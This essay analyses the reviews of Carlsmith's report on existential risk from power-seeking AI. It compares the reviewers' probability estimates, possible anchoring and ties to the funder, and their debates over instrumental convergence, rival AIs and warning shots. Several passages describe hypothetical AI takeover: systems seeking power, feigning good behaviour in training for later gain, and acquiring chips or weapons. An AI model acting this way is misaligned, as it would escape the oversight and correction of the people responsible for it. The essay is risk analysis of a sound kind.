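When the reviews appeared, one reader wondered why so few of the reviewers were mainstream machine learning researchers. Carlsmith replied that the reviewers had become involved in different ways. Open Philanthropy approached a few because they had well-developed views that disagreed with the report, some more pessimistic and some more optimistic, and it wanted the best objections from each side. It asked a few others because they were thoughtful people with different backgrounds. A few responded to a note inviting reviews from people at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The rest came through various other channels. Carlsmith said he would have liked more reviews from machine learning researchers, but learning their reactions in particular had not been the priority.

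Recruiting some reviewers because they think the author's estimate is too high and others because they think it is too low is a reasonable way to find objections, but a poor way to measure opinion. The author's estimate will tend to fall in the middle of theirs, and the median and range of the reviewers' answers will reflect whom the funder invited as much as facts about AI.

Carlsmith posted the draft publicly in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* and welcomed feedback, so anyone could comment on it as well. The main differences between the people on the list and other commenters were that those on the list had the form and that Open Philanthropy gathered their answers in one place.

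Carlsmith published the first ten reviews on 16 December 2021 in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021). He added Lifland's in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023. Lifland had already posted excerpts from his review on a public forum, where he linked to the earlier reviews and compared his main complaint with one of Soares's. His review therefore responds to the other critics as well as to the report, which makes it better informed but less independent.

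The dates also matter when comparing the estimates. Aschenbrenner's form, dated August 2021, describes his views as of about July, nearly two years before Levinstein's review was added to the list. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10% in between, but the table still gives his original 5%. That is the right figure for comparing the reviewers' estimates with the report they read, but the table is not a record of what Carlsmith or the reviewers believe now.

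Two of the first ten reviewers are anonymous. Carlsmith describes one as a software engineer on an AI research team and the other as an academic computer scientist. Open Philanthropy told reviewers that it preferred to publish their names to give readers more context, but that anonymity was fine. The option may have brought in people who would otherwise have refused, and these two were closer to the technical side of the subject than many invited critics would be. But readers can't look up their earlier work or check whether they had any connection to the funder. Going by Carlsmith's wording, the economist who declined publication objected only to making the review public "in this format".

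### Did Carlsmith's numbers influence theirs?

Anchoring happens when people's estimates shift toward a number they have already seen. The form showed reviewers Carlsmith's list of credences only after they had answered on all six premises, but this did little to prevent anchoring, because the form's first instruction was to read the report, which contained those credences.

Four of the eleven reviewers who gave a separate probability for Incentives chose exactly Carlsmith's 80%. They were Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel, Christian Tarsney and David Wallace. Aschenbrenner was plainly starting from Carlsmith's figures and changing those he had a reason to change. He wrote that Carlsmith "gives 80%; that seems right to me", and on two later premises he said he would "accept" Carlsmith's 40% and 65%. When he disagreed about disempowerment, he wrote "20%?" and put Carlsmith's 40% beside it. For his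 overall estimate he listed only the three premises where his numbers differed from Carlsmith's.

A reviewer who adopts the author's number may still honestly agree with it. Someone who is persuaded by a long argument and has no better number can sensibly use the author's. But readers are mistaken if they count the adopted number as a second, independent estimate.

Garfinkel's 80% is harder to interpret, because he didn't mention Carlsmith's figure and had his own reasons. The form listed three arguments for expecting strong incentives: planning and strategic awareness are useful, available techniques may make systems with these abilities the most efficient to build, and sophisticated systems may develop them anyway. Aschenbrenner put the most weight on usefulness. Garfinkel was mainly persuaded by the argument about available techniques, and doubted that planning was inherently useful. They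 may have reached the same probability independently, but they could also easily have agreed with Carlsmith's conclusion and adopted his number.

The rest of the reviewer table offers a rough check. Excluding Soares, who combined premises, eleven reviewers gave 64 probabilities for individual premises. Nine of these equal Carlsmith's, including three from Aschenbrenner. No reviewer matched Carlsmith's probability for disempowerment.

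Some matches could be coincidence, because people often choose round numbers like 80%. But on the other five premises, reviewers answered exactly 80% in only 4 of 53 cases. At that rate, about one of the eleven answers for Incentives would be 80%, and there were four. Small clusters do also form without a published figure as an anchor, since three other reviewers answered 50% on the same premise. The four matches most likely have mixed causes. Aschenbrenner adopted the 80%, and the other three may have done the same or simply thought that strong incentives were likely.

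Anchoring on this premise can't have changed the overall estimates much anyway. If one of the four had privately believed 60%, that reviewer's overall estimate would have fallen by a quarter, while the reviewers' estimates differ by a factor of millions. Anchoring could matter more on a disputed premise. If Aschenbrenner had used Garfinkel's 15% for alignment difficulty instead of accepting 40%, his overall estimate would have dropped from about 0.5% to 0.2%.

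Exact matches are only the most visible sign of anchoring. A reviewer who would have said 5% might say 15% after reading 40% in the draft, and the table would not show the difference. Open Philanthropy could have tested for this by giving half of the reviewers a draft without the numbers.

### Ties to the funder

It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy paid these reviewers. Neither the form nor Carlsmith's post mentions a fee. The post does mention that Open Philanthropy funded the panel of superforecasters that later reviewed the report, but the omission is only weak evidence that the first reviewers were unpaid.

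The published list gives reviewers' names without their employers, so readers also cannot tell how many depended on the funder in other ways. The note to the Global Priorities Institute shows that Open Philanthropy recruited partly through an institution it already knew. David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate, has a connection to the institute through *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, his critique of arguments like Carlsmith's, which appeared in its working paper series in 2024. That paper does not establish where he worked when he wrote his review.

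Garfinkel's connection to the report itself is better documented. He had seen earlier drafts and discussed them with Carlsmith, who thanked him for his feedback and called his work on AI risk arguments an important inspiration. Garfinkel wrote that the report would probably have changed his mind on more points if he had not already encountered many of its arguments. In journal peer review, an editor might well have ruled him out as too close to the work. Here the closeness seems to have helped, as he wrote one of the most detailed critiques and put the risk at less than a tenth of Carlsmith's figure.

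The strongest evidence that Open Philanthropy wasn't looking for endorsements is that it published reviews that disagreed sharply with the report's 5% estimate. Soares thought 5% was much too low and gave a figure above 77%, while Thorstad gave 0.00002%. A funder that wanted flattering reviews would have had little reason to invite either man, or to put their numbers in the same table as the author's.

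Dependence on the funder could still have affected who did not take part. Even the harshest reviewers thought the report worth reading closely, and most were willing to fill in a long form about it. Open Philanthropy did not publish a list of the people who declined, so readers can't tell whether they included the dismissive critics Karnofsky had worried about.

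## How far apart were the reviewers' probabilities?

Nate Soares put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at more than 77%, nearly four million times David Thorstad's 0.00002%. Seven of the twelve reviewers gave figures below Carlsmith's 5%, and five gave figures above it. Two reviewers reached the same overall number for nearly opposite reasons. But two whose overall figures differed by a factor of millions agreed almost exactly on whether APS systems would be feasible by 2070.

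### The numbers

These are the figures from the reviewer table, from the lowest overall probability to the highest.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% or >0.99% (unclear) | 50% | missing | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% (possible misreading) | <0.001% |
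| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | missing | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| *Joe Carlsmith (for reference)* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
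| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | merged with next | 95% | merged with last | merged with last | 95% | >77% |

Soares's row looks odd because he did not use the six premises. Carlsmith's appendix has a shorter version of the argument with three premises: APS systems become feasible, safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use, and the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares gave these 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought 77% was a bit too low, partly because he saw some risk from scenarios that don't quite meet all three conditions. Most of his hope came from doubt about the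 first premise, the possibility that "we have more time than I expect".

Anonymous 2's row is the least reliable. The table's compiler noted that this reviewer may have misread the catastrophe premise. Without the tiny probability for that premise, the reviewer's other answers would give an overall probability of up to 0.5% (50% for incentives times 1% for disempowerment), which is 500 times the published upper bound of 0.001%.

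The last column is not always the product of the others. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% because he distrusted the multiplication. Lifland's 30% is the product of his answers, and he would have said 35–40% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by any route.

### Why no average will do

The median of the twelve overall probabilities is 2.75%. For the ten reviews that Carlsmith published first, it is 2%. The mean of all twelve is about 17%, counting Soares as 77% and Anonymous 2 as 0.001%, but Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland account for 172 of the 201 percentage points in the sum. The mean of the other nine is 3.3%.

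A single very low figure can pull down a geometric mean, which multiplies the twelve figures and takes the twelfth root. Here it comes to about 1%, and dropping Thorstad alone would raise it to 2.7%. Multiplying the median answers on each premise gives 8% or 9%, depending on how one treats the unclear cells. That is about three times the median overall figure, because most reviewers seriously doubted at least one premise, but they doubted different ones.

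Open Philanthropy gathered these reviews from various sources rather than from a random sample, so none of these numbers estimates what experts in general think. In a random survey, each extra respondent tends to bring the average closer to the opinion of the whole group. Here, the effect of adding a reviewer depends mostly on who happened to take part. Adding the last two reviewers, Lifland and Levinstein, raised the median from 2% to 2.75%. If two people with the views of Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner had joined instead, the median would have fallen to 1.25%.

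### Where Kokotajlo and Thorstad part

Of the reviewers who gave a clear answer on all six premises, Kokotajlo and Thorstad were the furthest apart. Multiplying each reviewer's six probabilities gives 44% for Kokotajlo and 0.000022% for Thorstad, a ratio of about two million to one.

Each overall figure is the product of the probabilities for the six premises, so the ratio between the overall figures is the product of the ratios for each premise. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, which shows how much each premise contributes. One log10 unit is a factor of ten, and two units are a factor of a hundred.

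| Premise | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Ratio | Log10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 77% | 75% | 1.03 | 0.01 |
| Incentives | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 0.1% | 750 | 2.88 |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 30% | 3 | 0.48 |
| Disempowerment | 95% | 0.5% | 190 | 2.28 |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 98% | 1 | 0 |
| All six | 44% | 0.000022% | about 2 million | 6.30 |

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for 5.2 of the 6.3 units. If Thorstad had given Kokotajlo's answers on those two premises and kept his own on the other four, his probability would have been about 3%, slightly above the reviewers' median.

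Comparing the probabilities in percentage points would be misleading. The gaps on incentives (90% against 20%) and alignment difficulty (75% against 0.1%) are nearly the same size in percentage points, but replacing the higher figure with the lower one divides the final risk by 4.5 for incentives and by 750 for alignment difficulty.

The exact contributions are fragile because they depend heavily on very small probabilities. If Thorstad had written 1% for alignment difficulty instead of 0.1%, the total gap would have shrunk tenfold, to a factor of about 200,000, but the same two premises would still have contributed the most.

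### Other pairs split elsewhere

Wallace and Anonymous 1 both arrived at an overall probability of 2%. Wallace gave APS systems a 10% chance of becoming feasible by 2070, but thought high-impact failures were 95% likely if the first three premises held. Anonymous 1 gave 90% and 10% for the same two premises.

Wallace's overall figure is low almost entirely because he gave a low probability to APS systems becoming feasible by 2070. If they do become feasible by then, his other answers imply a 17% chance that they disempower humanity, about twice the 8% implied by Carlsmith's answers. With Carlsmith's 65% probability of feasibility by 2070, Wallace's overall figure would have been about 11%.

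Aschenbrenner also thought APS systems were unlikely to arrive by 2070, putting the probability at 25%. In his completed Open Philanthropy form, he calculated an overall probability of about 0.5% with his own timelines and about 1.3% with Carlsmith's. His total is a tenth of Carlsmith's, a gap of one log10 unit. Timelines account for 0.4 of that gap, and disempowerment and catastrophe for about 0.3 each, so timelines are the largest single source of the disagreement but less than half of it.

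Asking about a date as distant as 2070 can also make people's views look closer than they are. Kokotajlo gave a 77% chance of APS systems by 2070 and Carlsmith gave 65%, but in the comments under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance by 2030 and Carlsmith gave 20%. Kokotajlo thought this difference had little effect on what anyone should do. Carlsmith disagreed, and added that it would matter even more if an early arrival was also much more dangerous.

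### Who has changed their mind

No reviewer seems to have filled in the form a second time, so readers have to infer later views from other work.

Aschenbrenner appears to have changed his view the most since he filled in his form in 2021. In 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Longterm Wiki counts among that year's most prominent documents arguing that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) is near. This is hard to reconcile with the 25% chance he gave APS systems by 2070, though it isn't strictly a contradiction. In 2021 he thought APS systems were substantially less likely than human-level AI in general, because he expected the long-range planning they needed to be very hard to build.

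If he had become certain that APS systems were coming but kept his other five answers, his overall probability would have risen from 0.5% to 2.1%, which is still low. But shorter timelines would probably have changed some of those answers too. He wrote in the form that his long timelines were an important part of his optimism about alignment, since people would have "a lot more experience and tools" by the time the dangerous systems came.

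Kokotajlo's dates have shifted, but not by much. His median for APS systems was 2030 at the time of his review. He later became the lead author of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI far surpasses people by the end of the decade. Lifland, who worked on it with him, recalled in the podcast episode AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its dates were similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, now publishes regular forecasts. One of its main milestones is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

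The group's next forecast, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), brought the dates slightly closer again. Kokotajlo judged that the world was moving at about 75% of the scenario's speed, which would put the automated coder in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. Lifland wanted to set his forecast later than the date from the group's model, to allow for unnoticed mistakes in the model.

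An automated coder need not be an APS system, so these dates can't go directly into the timelines column. They are still relevant, because the group forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, and Carlsmith's premise likewise concerns what will be possible and affordable, even if nobody builds it. In 2022, Lifland put the probability of APS systems by 2070 at 65%. Given his current forecast, he would probably put it higher now.

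Kokotajlo's estimate of the danger has hardly changed. He gave 65% in his review, and a July 2026 interview with him ran under a headline about a 70% chance of AI going "horribly wrong", though the two figures may not cover the same period. In a commentary on the interview, Hamamoto (2026) points out that many people read the 70% as the probability of human extinction, when Kokotajlo meant a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control. That is close to what Carlsmith's premises describe.

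Soares and Thorstad, the reviewers with the most extreme probabilities, have kept their positions. Soares went on to write *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Carlsmith criticises one of the book's central arguments in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, so the disagreement between him and Soares that began with the report continues. Thorstad's review had asked for a better argument for instrumental convergence, the thesis that AI systems with a wide range of goals would all have reason to seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the leading defences of the thesis and concludes that none of them establishes a version strong enough for arguments like Carlsmith's.

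Wallace may have publicly expressed some concern about AI. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, mention a philosopher named David Wallace among the people who signed a 2023 statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. If he is the reviewer, as seems likely, he need not have changed his mind, because a 2% chance of losing control of the future is reason enough to sign.

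### What the evidence of 2026 can settle

The premise about timelines is the easiest to learn about early. If APS systems become feasible in the next few years, that premise is true, and Wallace's 10% will have been a poor forecast. Kokotajlo, who gave 77%, would score 7.7 times better than Wallace on the usual measure, the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. But Thorstad, who gave 75%, would score almost as well as Kokotajlo. With the first premise settled, Kokotajlo's six answers would multiply to 57% and Thorstad's to 0.00003%, still about two million times apart.

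The premises that divide those two are much harder to test. The premise about alignment difficulty compares how hard it is to build safe and unsafe versions of systems more capable than today's, so testing whether current models seek power in unintended ways provides only indirect evidence. A trillion dollars of damage from such systems would confirm the premise about high-impact failures, but a year without that damage would not refute it, because the deadline is 2070. Permanent disempowerment would leave nobody able to compare forecasts. Whether it would count as a catastrophe also depends partly on values, and Aschenbrenner gave that premise only 50% because he thought the AI's values might be better than ours.

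The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence. If Soares's 77% were spread evenly over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070, the risk would be about 3% a year, and the chance of getting through the first five years would be 86%. On Thorstad's figures, that chance is practically 100%. Five years without a catastrophe therefore favour Thorstad over Soares by a factor of only about 1.2, and by less if Soares expected most of the danger to come later.

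Whether APS systems are feasible by 2030 will be a better test. Kokotajlo put the probability at 50% and Carlsmith put it at 20%, so Kokotajlo will have given the correct outcome 2.5 times as much probability as Carlsmith if they are feasible by then, and Carlsmith will have given it 1.6 times as much as Kokotajlo if they are not.

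## What did the reviewers object to, and how did the author answer?

The reviewers who were less worried than Carlsmith mostly argued that people could keep a misaligned AI in check, or that developers could train AI systems not to seek power. The more worried reviewers expected the danger to arrive sooner and institutions to handle it badly. Carlsmith answered many of these objections at length. He conceded more to Garfinkel than to any other reviewer, on the question of why an AI would seek power at all, but he kept the report's six premises and his original credences for them.

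### Would rival AIs keep one another in check?

Aschenbrenner thought people would correct AI failures much more easily than Carlsmith expected. On Open Philanthropy's form, he compared a misaligned AI to China, which he called a probably power-seeking agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He argued that competition keeps such agents in check, and that society keeps Amazon more or less in line with what people want. He expected the same of AI, because an APS system would appear in a world that already had many other advanced AIs, including some for cyber defence. He saw only two main ways these checks could fail: one system could suddenly leap far ahead of everything else, or many systems could deceive people in the same way for years.

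Carlsmith replied that rivalry among AI systems would not necessarily help people. Humans compete with each other and no single human has taken over the world, yet chimpanzees have lost nearly all their power to humans as a group. He asked Aschenbrenner to imagine powerful AI systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They might be evenly enough matched to hold each other in check, but people would still be powerless in a world organised around clicks.

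The comparison with chimpanzees defeats the general argument from competition. China and Amazon are reassuring examples only because the agents that restrain them are also human. But the comparison doesn't show that people would end up like chimpanzees, because chimpanzees never designed humans, tested them or decided where to use them.

Carlsmith narrowed the disagreement to two ways people might stay competitive. They might build safe APS systems about as capable as the dangerous ones, or they might fail at that and rely on other advantages, such as narrower AI tools, control of computer chips and existing armies. He thought safe systems would be a real solution if anyone could build them, but that the other advantages would at best delay the problem while AI kept improving. The alignment premise, which comes before disempowerment in his argument, already assumes that safe systems are much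 harder to build, so Aschenbrenner's optimism about disempowerment has to rest mainly on the other advantages.

Aschenbrenner argued that a rogue system needs computing power, and that a navy can stop shipments of chips while missiles destroy data centres. Carlsmith answered that training takes far more computation than running a finished system, so a rogue AI might not need a large share of the world's chips to build, say, a biological weapon. It might also hide its equipment or buy what it needs. Aschenbrenner also expected it to be fairly easy to tell one AI to fight another, as the American and Chinese militaries would do with theirs. Carlsmith replied that a misaligned system is unreliable in this role, and that anyone who wants it to win has a reason to give it more resources and autonomy.

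Aschenbrenner also found it implausible that so many different systems would all fail together. Carlsmith answers persuasively that the failures could have a common cause. If nobody has worked out how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one, so the systems could all fail without cooperating or planning a joint deception.

Carlsmith granted that it would help if people could get AI systems to expose one another's deception. He took some comfort from the complicated bargaining he expected between people and misaligned AIs that are not yet very powerful. He also welcomed a challenge to his assumption that planning and strategic awareness give an AI an advantage in gaining power. If narrower tools turned out just as good at science, strategy and persuasion, he wrote, that would be "a big source of comfort". Levinstein also asked for more on the balance of power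 between aligned and misaligned systems and the advantages people have besides intelligence.

### What counts as planning?

Carlsmith's argument applies only to AI systems that plan, and several reviewers were unsure what that meant. Thorstad wanted more clarity about planning and how much strategic awareness the argument required. Aschenbrenner found the boundary between planning and strategic awareness fuzzy, and Carlsmith answered by briefly restating his definitions.

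Garfinkel pursued the question furthest. In his copy of Open Philanthropy's form, he treated planning as a way of improving behaviour through internal simulation instead of real experience. For example, someone with errands to run may think of an inefficient route and then, after a few minutes' thought, find a better one without driving either. He argued that a feedforward network, which passes each input once through a fixed series of layers, could never plan in this sense, no matter how large. Carlsmith disagreed, saying that such a network might in principle simulate the effects of several actions before choosing one, and that this was the kind of thinking he was worried about.

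In the comments under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, they went on to discuss AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its neural network suggests moves, and its search procedure plays out possible continuations before the program picks a move. Garfinkel said that the full program plans and the network alone does not. With search, the program can find a better move if it gets more time, whereas the network's own answer is fixed by its training. Kokotajlo thought that a large enough network, trained for long enough, would do something like search internally. Garfinkel accepted this under a looser definition of planning, but only for a network with a huge number of layers. Another reader thought "huge" was too strong, because an experiment had found that training a larger network could replace search with a reasonable amount of extra computation.

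Carlsmith then named two kinds of planning after himself and Garfinkel. An agent does "Joe-planning" if simulations help determine what it does now, and "Ben-planning" if the simulations also improve its policy for later. Giving an agent the same problem twice can help tell them apart, because a Ben-planner may do better the second time thanks to its earlier thinking. Carlsmith accepted that Ben-planning is more dangerous, because a system that changes its own behaviour without new data is more likely to surprise people. But his argument needed only Joe-planning, since a system that models the consequences of its actions can notice that power would be useful.

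Soares thought Carlsmith's idea of planning was too narrow. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he counted any AI that could design a working nanomachine as a planner, even if it only produced drawings for people to build from. Carlsmith was sympathetic, but asked whether such an AI might work more like an animal following instinct. A squirrel hides nuts for the winter without thinking of other things that would help it survive, and an AI that designed machines this way might never notice that power would help it. Soares agreed that such a method would be the best hope anyone knew of, though he did not expect it to work.

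The discussion made the definition clearer but did not settle how much risk planning adds, and Garfinkel said he was still confused about that. He had written that the most relevant evidence would be models that perform dramatically better with more time to think. The models that arrived in 2024 do improve when they spend longer computing an answer, but developers trained them to work that way, so they are weaker evidence that planning emerges by itself.

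Garfinkel also asked what counts as a single AI system. Thousands of people and many computer programs developed the International Space Station together, and he suggested that AI might take over such work as a similar network of separate models. He was more optimistic about that world, where dangerous behaviour would come from interactions among the parts and keeping people involved would be more useful. Carlsmith agreed, and added that Google is an agent in some sense, but that predicting its behaviour as if it were a very large human would often fail. He still wanted the argument to cover such networks, because otherwise readers who expect AI to be modular might conclude that none of it applied to them.

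### Do most goals give an AI a reason to seek power?

Carlsmith's case for the alignment premise depends on a strong form of instrumental convergence. He argued that if an APS system sometimes misbehaves because its objectives are wrong, it will very probably also seek power in unintended ways in some situations. Garfinkel agreed that power is useful for most possible goals but found Carlsmith's stronger claim the least convincing part of the report.

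He gave the example of an AI that is trained with human feedback to avoid violence and fire exits. It learns to avoid violence everywhere, but its training environment had only one fire exit, so it later walks through others. This AI is misaligned, because a flaw in its values makes it do something its makers didn't want, but it has no tendency to seize power.

Garfinkel's toy car makes the point more generally. The car can start its engine or leave it off, and if it starts the engine it then makes a series of choices about speed. Suppose it makes five choices, each among ten speeds. There are then

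10⁵ = 100,000

possible trips with the engine on and exactly one with the engine off, so starting the engine is the best move for almost any goal someone might pick at random. With a hundred speeds, the number of trips rises to 10¹⁰. But a trainer who punishes the car for starting its engine can teach it to stay still just as easily in both cases. How many goals power would serve is a different matter from how hard it is to train an AI not to seek it. Garfinkel acknowledged that the example was as simple as possible and that instrumental convergence might matter more in complicated cases.

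He also distrusted talk of an AI's "objectives" because it makes people imagine something that pursues goals single-mindedly. He gave the example of a couch potato, who can plan and knows what power is but mostly plays video games. Carlsmith answered that even a couch potato would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, and that it would be difficult to build one that also outperforms people at science, strategy and hacking. He conceded, though, that people who are very good at science can be like couch potatoes in many ways.

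They also disagreed about what to learn from evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures that want other things. Garfinkel argued that human power-seeking is poor evidence about AI, because violence and domination often paid off for our ancestors. He recalled high-end estimates of past violence that imply perhaps 0.25 murders for each person who passed on their genes. He contrasted this with AI developers, who would almost never reward an AI for murder and might regularly reward it for letting someone switch it off. Carlsmith was using evolution to make a narrower point, that selecting for a result does not necessarily produce a mind that aims at it. For example, most men don't donate sperm, even though they could pass on more genes that way.

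Carlsmith said that training AI systems directly against seeking power might work, and called it one of his main sources of optimism. But he worried that a system trained not to kill might find a loophole, such as freezing people instead. Developers also can't punish every kind of power-seeking, because a useful AI needs to seek some power, for example by learning new information.

Garfinkel asked how training could turn a harmless personal assistant into a world conqueror. He argued that the stages in between would include clumsy attempts at conquest, which trainers would have to keep rewarding. Carlsmith replied that training might instead first give an AI an objective such as learning as much science as possible. The AI might then realise that it can pursue this more freely later if it behaves well now, and the trainers would reward its good behaviour without seeing the motive. He admitted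 that this was "a pretty specific kind of story" and said he would feel a lot better if he knew it would never happen.

Carlsmith made his largest concessions here. He agreed that he needed to think more clearly about cases like the fire exits. He also thought it might be better to ask directly how likely an AI is to seek power, instead of first asking whether it is misaligned in any way. Garfinkel had observed that planes crash unless engineers work to prevent it, while no sensible way of making trousers produces a pair that explodes. He added that nobody yet knows whether AI is more like planes or trousers. Carlsmith liked the comparison and wrote that "things are really looking up" if power-seeking is not a natural failure for AI.

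Thorstad gave the alignment premise a probability of only 0.1%, and he has continued to develop his doubts about instrumental convergence. Writing about the report in 2023, he accepted that more power would help an agent reach its goals, which is true of almost anything, including toddlers and toads. But he argued that it doesn't follow that the agent will try to take power from humanity. In a 2024 working paper, he made a similar distinction in the best-known statement of the thesis, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and challenged Carlsmith's use of instrumental convergence to argue that alignment is difficult.

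Thorstad is right that an agent won't necessarily seek power just because power is useful, since its choice also depends on what it would have to give up to try and how likely it is to fail. But a toad doesn't know how to take over the world, and Carlsmith included strategic awareness in his definition so that the argument would cover only systems that understand what they could gain from power. This answers part of Thorstad's objection but not Garfinkel's, because an AI can understand the value of power and still consistently refuse to seize it. Thorstad's figure of 0.1% is also hard to justify from his argument, because if Carlsmith's case for the premise is weak, readers should be less sure that it is true, but not almost certain that it is false.

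### Will people understand AI by the time they can build it?

Wallace suspected nobody could build an APS system without learning a lot about what gives an AI its goals. He doubted developers would teach goals through anything as crude as training data. One of the anonymous reviewers thought making AI more capable might require better control over how it makes decisions. Aschenbrenner expected developers to solve the basic problems of alignment, because an AI that doesn't do roughly what people want isn't worth selling.

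Machine learning as Carlsmith described it counts against this hope, because developers can often get a system to do something long before they understand how it does it. Progress since 2021 supports his description. Most of the improvement has come from more computation, according to Alexander's retrospective on the biological anchors report, and developers still rely heavily on training data. Wallace could be right if these methods prove too weak to produce APS systems, which would fit the 10% probability he gave for such systems becoming feasible by 2070.

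Aschenbrenner's point about commercial pressure has held up better, but it applies more narrowly. Commercial pressure gives companies a reason to fix failures that customers notice, but much less reason to look for an AI that behaves well because it expects to gain by it later. He agreed that this kind of deception was the important case and wanted the report to say much more about it.

### Would losing power to AI be a catastrophe?

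Carlsmith was 95% sure that an AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe, and Aschenbrenner gave two reasons for a much lower number. He expected people to fight hard against an AI with terrible goals and probably win, so the AIs that did take over would mostly be ones nobody minded very much. An AI might maximise economic output, for example, and neglect opera. For most people, he thought, this would be more like the wrong political party winning an election than like the Nazis conquering the world. He also suspected that an AI's values might be better than ours. Evolution, though crude, produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, so training might do the same.

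Carlsmith thought that in most of these scenarios people would badly want to stop the AI and fail. He argued that its goals need not be evil to be disastrous. If they have nothing to do with what people care about, and the AI pursues them hard enough, there may be little left that anyone values. He did not expect intelligence to lead every mind to the right values, and he asked whether Aschenbrenner was really undecided about which values were more worth pursuing, his own or those of an AI trained into wanting mainly clicks on a website.

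That is a good challenge to the claim about better values, but it doesn't show how likely such an extreme goal is. Part of the disagreement was more about people than AI. Carlsmith noticed that Aschenbrenner was pessimistic about where humanity was heading anyway, which would make losing control seem less bad.

Tarsney thought that in some of these futures people should have handed over power voluntarily but failed to. Garfinkel raised the related possibility that humans in charge might treat conscious AI systems terribly. He was also unsure which futures would count as disempowerment, and asked about the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where computer copies of human brains do nearly all the work. Carlsmith leaned towards counting the copies as human, so their power would not be a loss for humanity. He was less sure about a future in which people gave up power through a series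 of trades that each seemed fair, but led to an outcome most people would not have wanted on reflection. Carlsmith would not worry about a benevolent AI dictator if people could still use vast resources as they liked.

Agreement here would have changed the total less than agreement about alignment. With Aschenbrenner's 50% in place of 95%, Carlsmith's calculation becomes

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.50 ≈ 0.027, or 2.7%.

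This is roughly half his original estimate. Garfinkel's 15% for alignment difficulty would have cut it by more than 60%.

### Would anyone act on a warning?

Soares thought people could fail at alignment even if it was not extraordinarily difficult, as long as it took longer than the time between the first team building a sufficiently capable AI and somebody deploying one. He compared hoping that alignment would be easy to hoping that a new program would have no bugs. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he imagined an AI that drafts plans to kill everyone and a company that retrains it until the plans no longer appear, despite objections that this only hides the problem. He also imagined a company that knows its system is unsafe but releases it because a government has already deployed a stolen copy.

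Carlsmith found the stolen copy easy to imagine. But he thought the head of an AI company who saw a literal plan to exterminate humanity would react much more strongly than Soares expected. He was less confident about reactions to subtler signs. He also expected researchers to spend years working with systems advanced enough to teach them something about the real problem, and he expected long delays before anyone used such systems for the most dangerous jobs. He thought no military would put its nuclear weapons under the control of the first advanced AI it acquired.

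Reviewers on both sides used the pandemic as evidence. Soares cited the world's response to the coronavirus as proof of incompetence. Aschenbrenner argued that societies are far too cautious about new technology, since the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was suspended over very rare side effects and no country ran trials in 2020 that deliberately infected volunteers. Carlsmith took both points seriously, but he told Soares that incompetence can sometimes help, as when small accidents provoke a huge backlash, and reminded Aschenbrenner that scientists had still done risky experiments on viruses. The pandemic can't settle much about AI, because it supports both the view that societies would ban dangerous systems and the view that they would fail to notice them.

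The reviewers disagreed more specifically about warning shots, failures that are bad enough to alarm people but still reversible. Soares thought few AI systems could cause such a failure without also being able to cause an irreversible one. Kokotajlo thought much of the optimism about AI depended on these warnings, and that the world could fail to get a suitable one in many ways. One anonymous reviewer was much more hopeful that warnings and ordinary correction would prevent major failures, and the other pointed out that warnings might come from people misusing AI. Nanda wanted the report to treat warning shots as a separate variable.

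Carlsmith partly agreed with Soares. When Aschenbrenner suggested that a frightening accident might lead to a worldwide moratorium, Carlsmith replied in Open Philanthropy's form that an AI able to cause such an accident but unable to succeed might fall within "a narrow band". He could still be more optimistic than Soares because he expected researchers to learn mostly from everyday work with weaker systems rather than from one great shock.

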